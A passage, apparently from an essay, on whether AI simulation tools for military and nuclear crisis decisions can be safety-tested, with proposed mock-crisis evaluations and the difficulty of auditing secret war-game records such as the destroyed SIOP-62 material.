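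A government that can't meet a standard could also lower it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that long-established principles of safety engineering would already rule out many AI systems for military use, and that critics have paid too little attention to how weaker risk thresholds undermine those principles.

Peters could reply that nobody demands a safety case for a president's intuition, which isn't based on any record of nuclear wars either. This is a strong argument against banning the tools and leaving the decision to guesswork. It also suggests comparing people who decide with the simulation to people who decide without it, in mock crises where the organisers know facts that the players don't. Such a test could show whether the tool helps people find hidden dangers or makes them overlook alternatives, but not whether its predictions about Red were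 right, because the organisers would also have to invent Red's replies.

An audit of these war games would need the failed runs and records of the arguments over assumptions. Governments have strong reasons to keep such records secret, and General Power destroyed the SIOP-62 game material, which would have left an auditor very little to examine.
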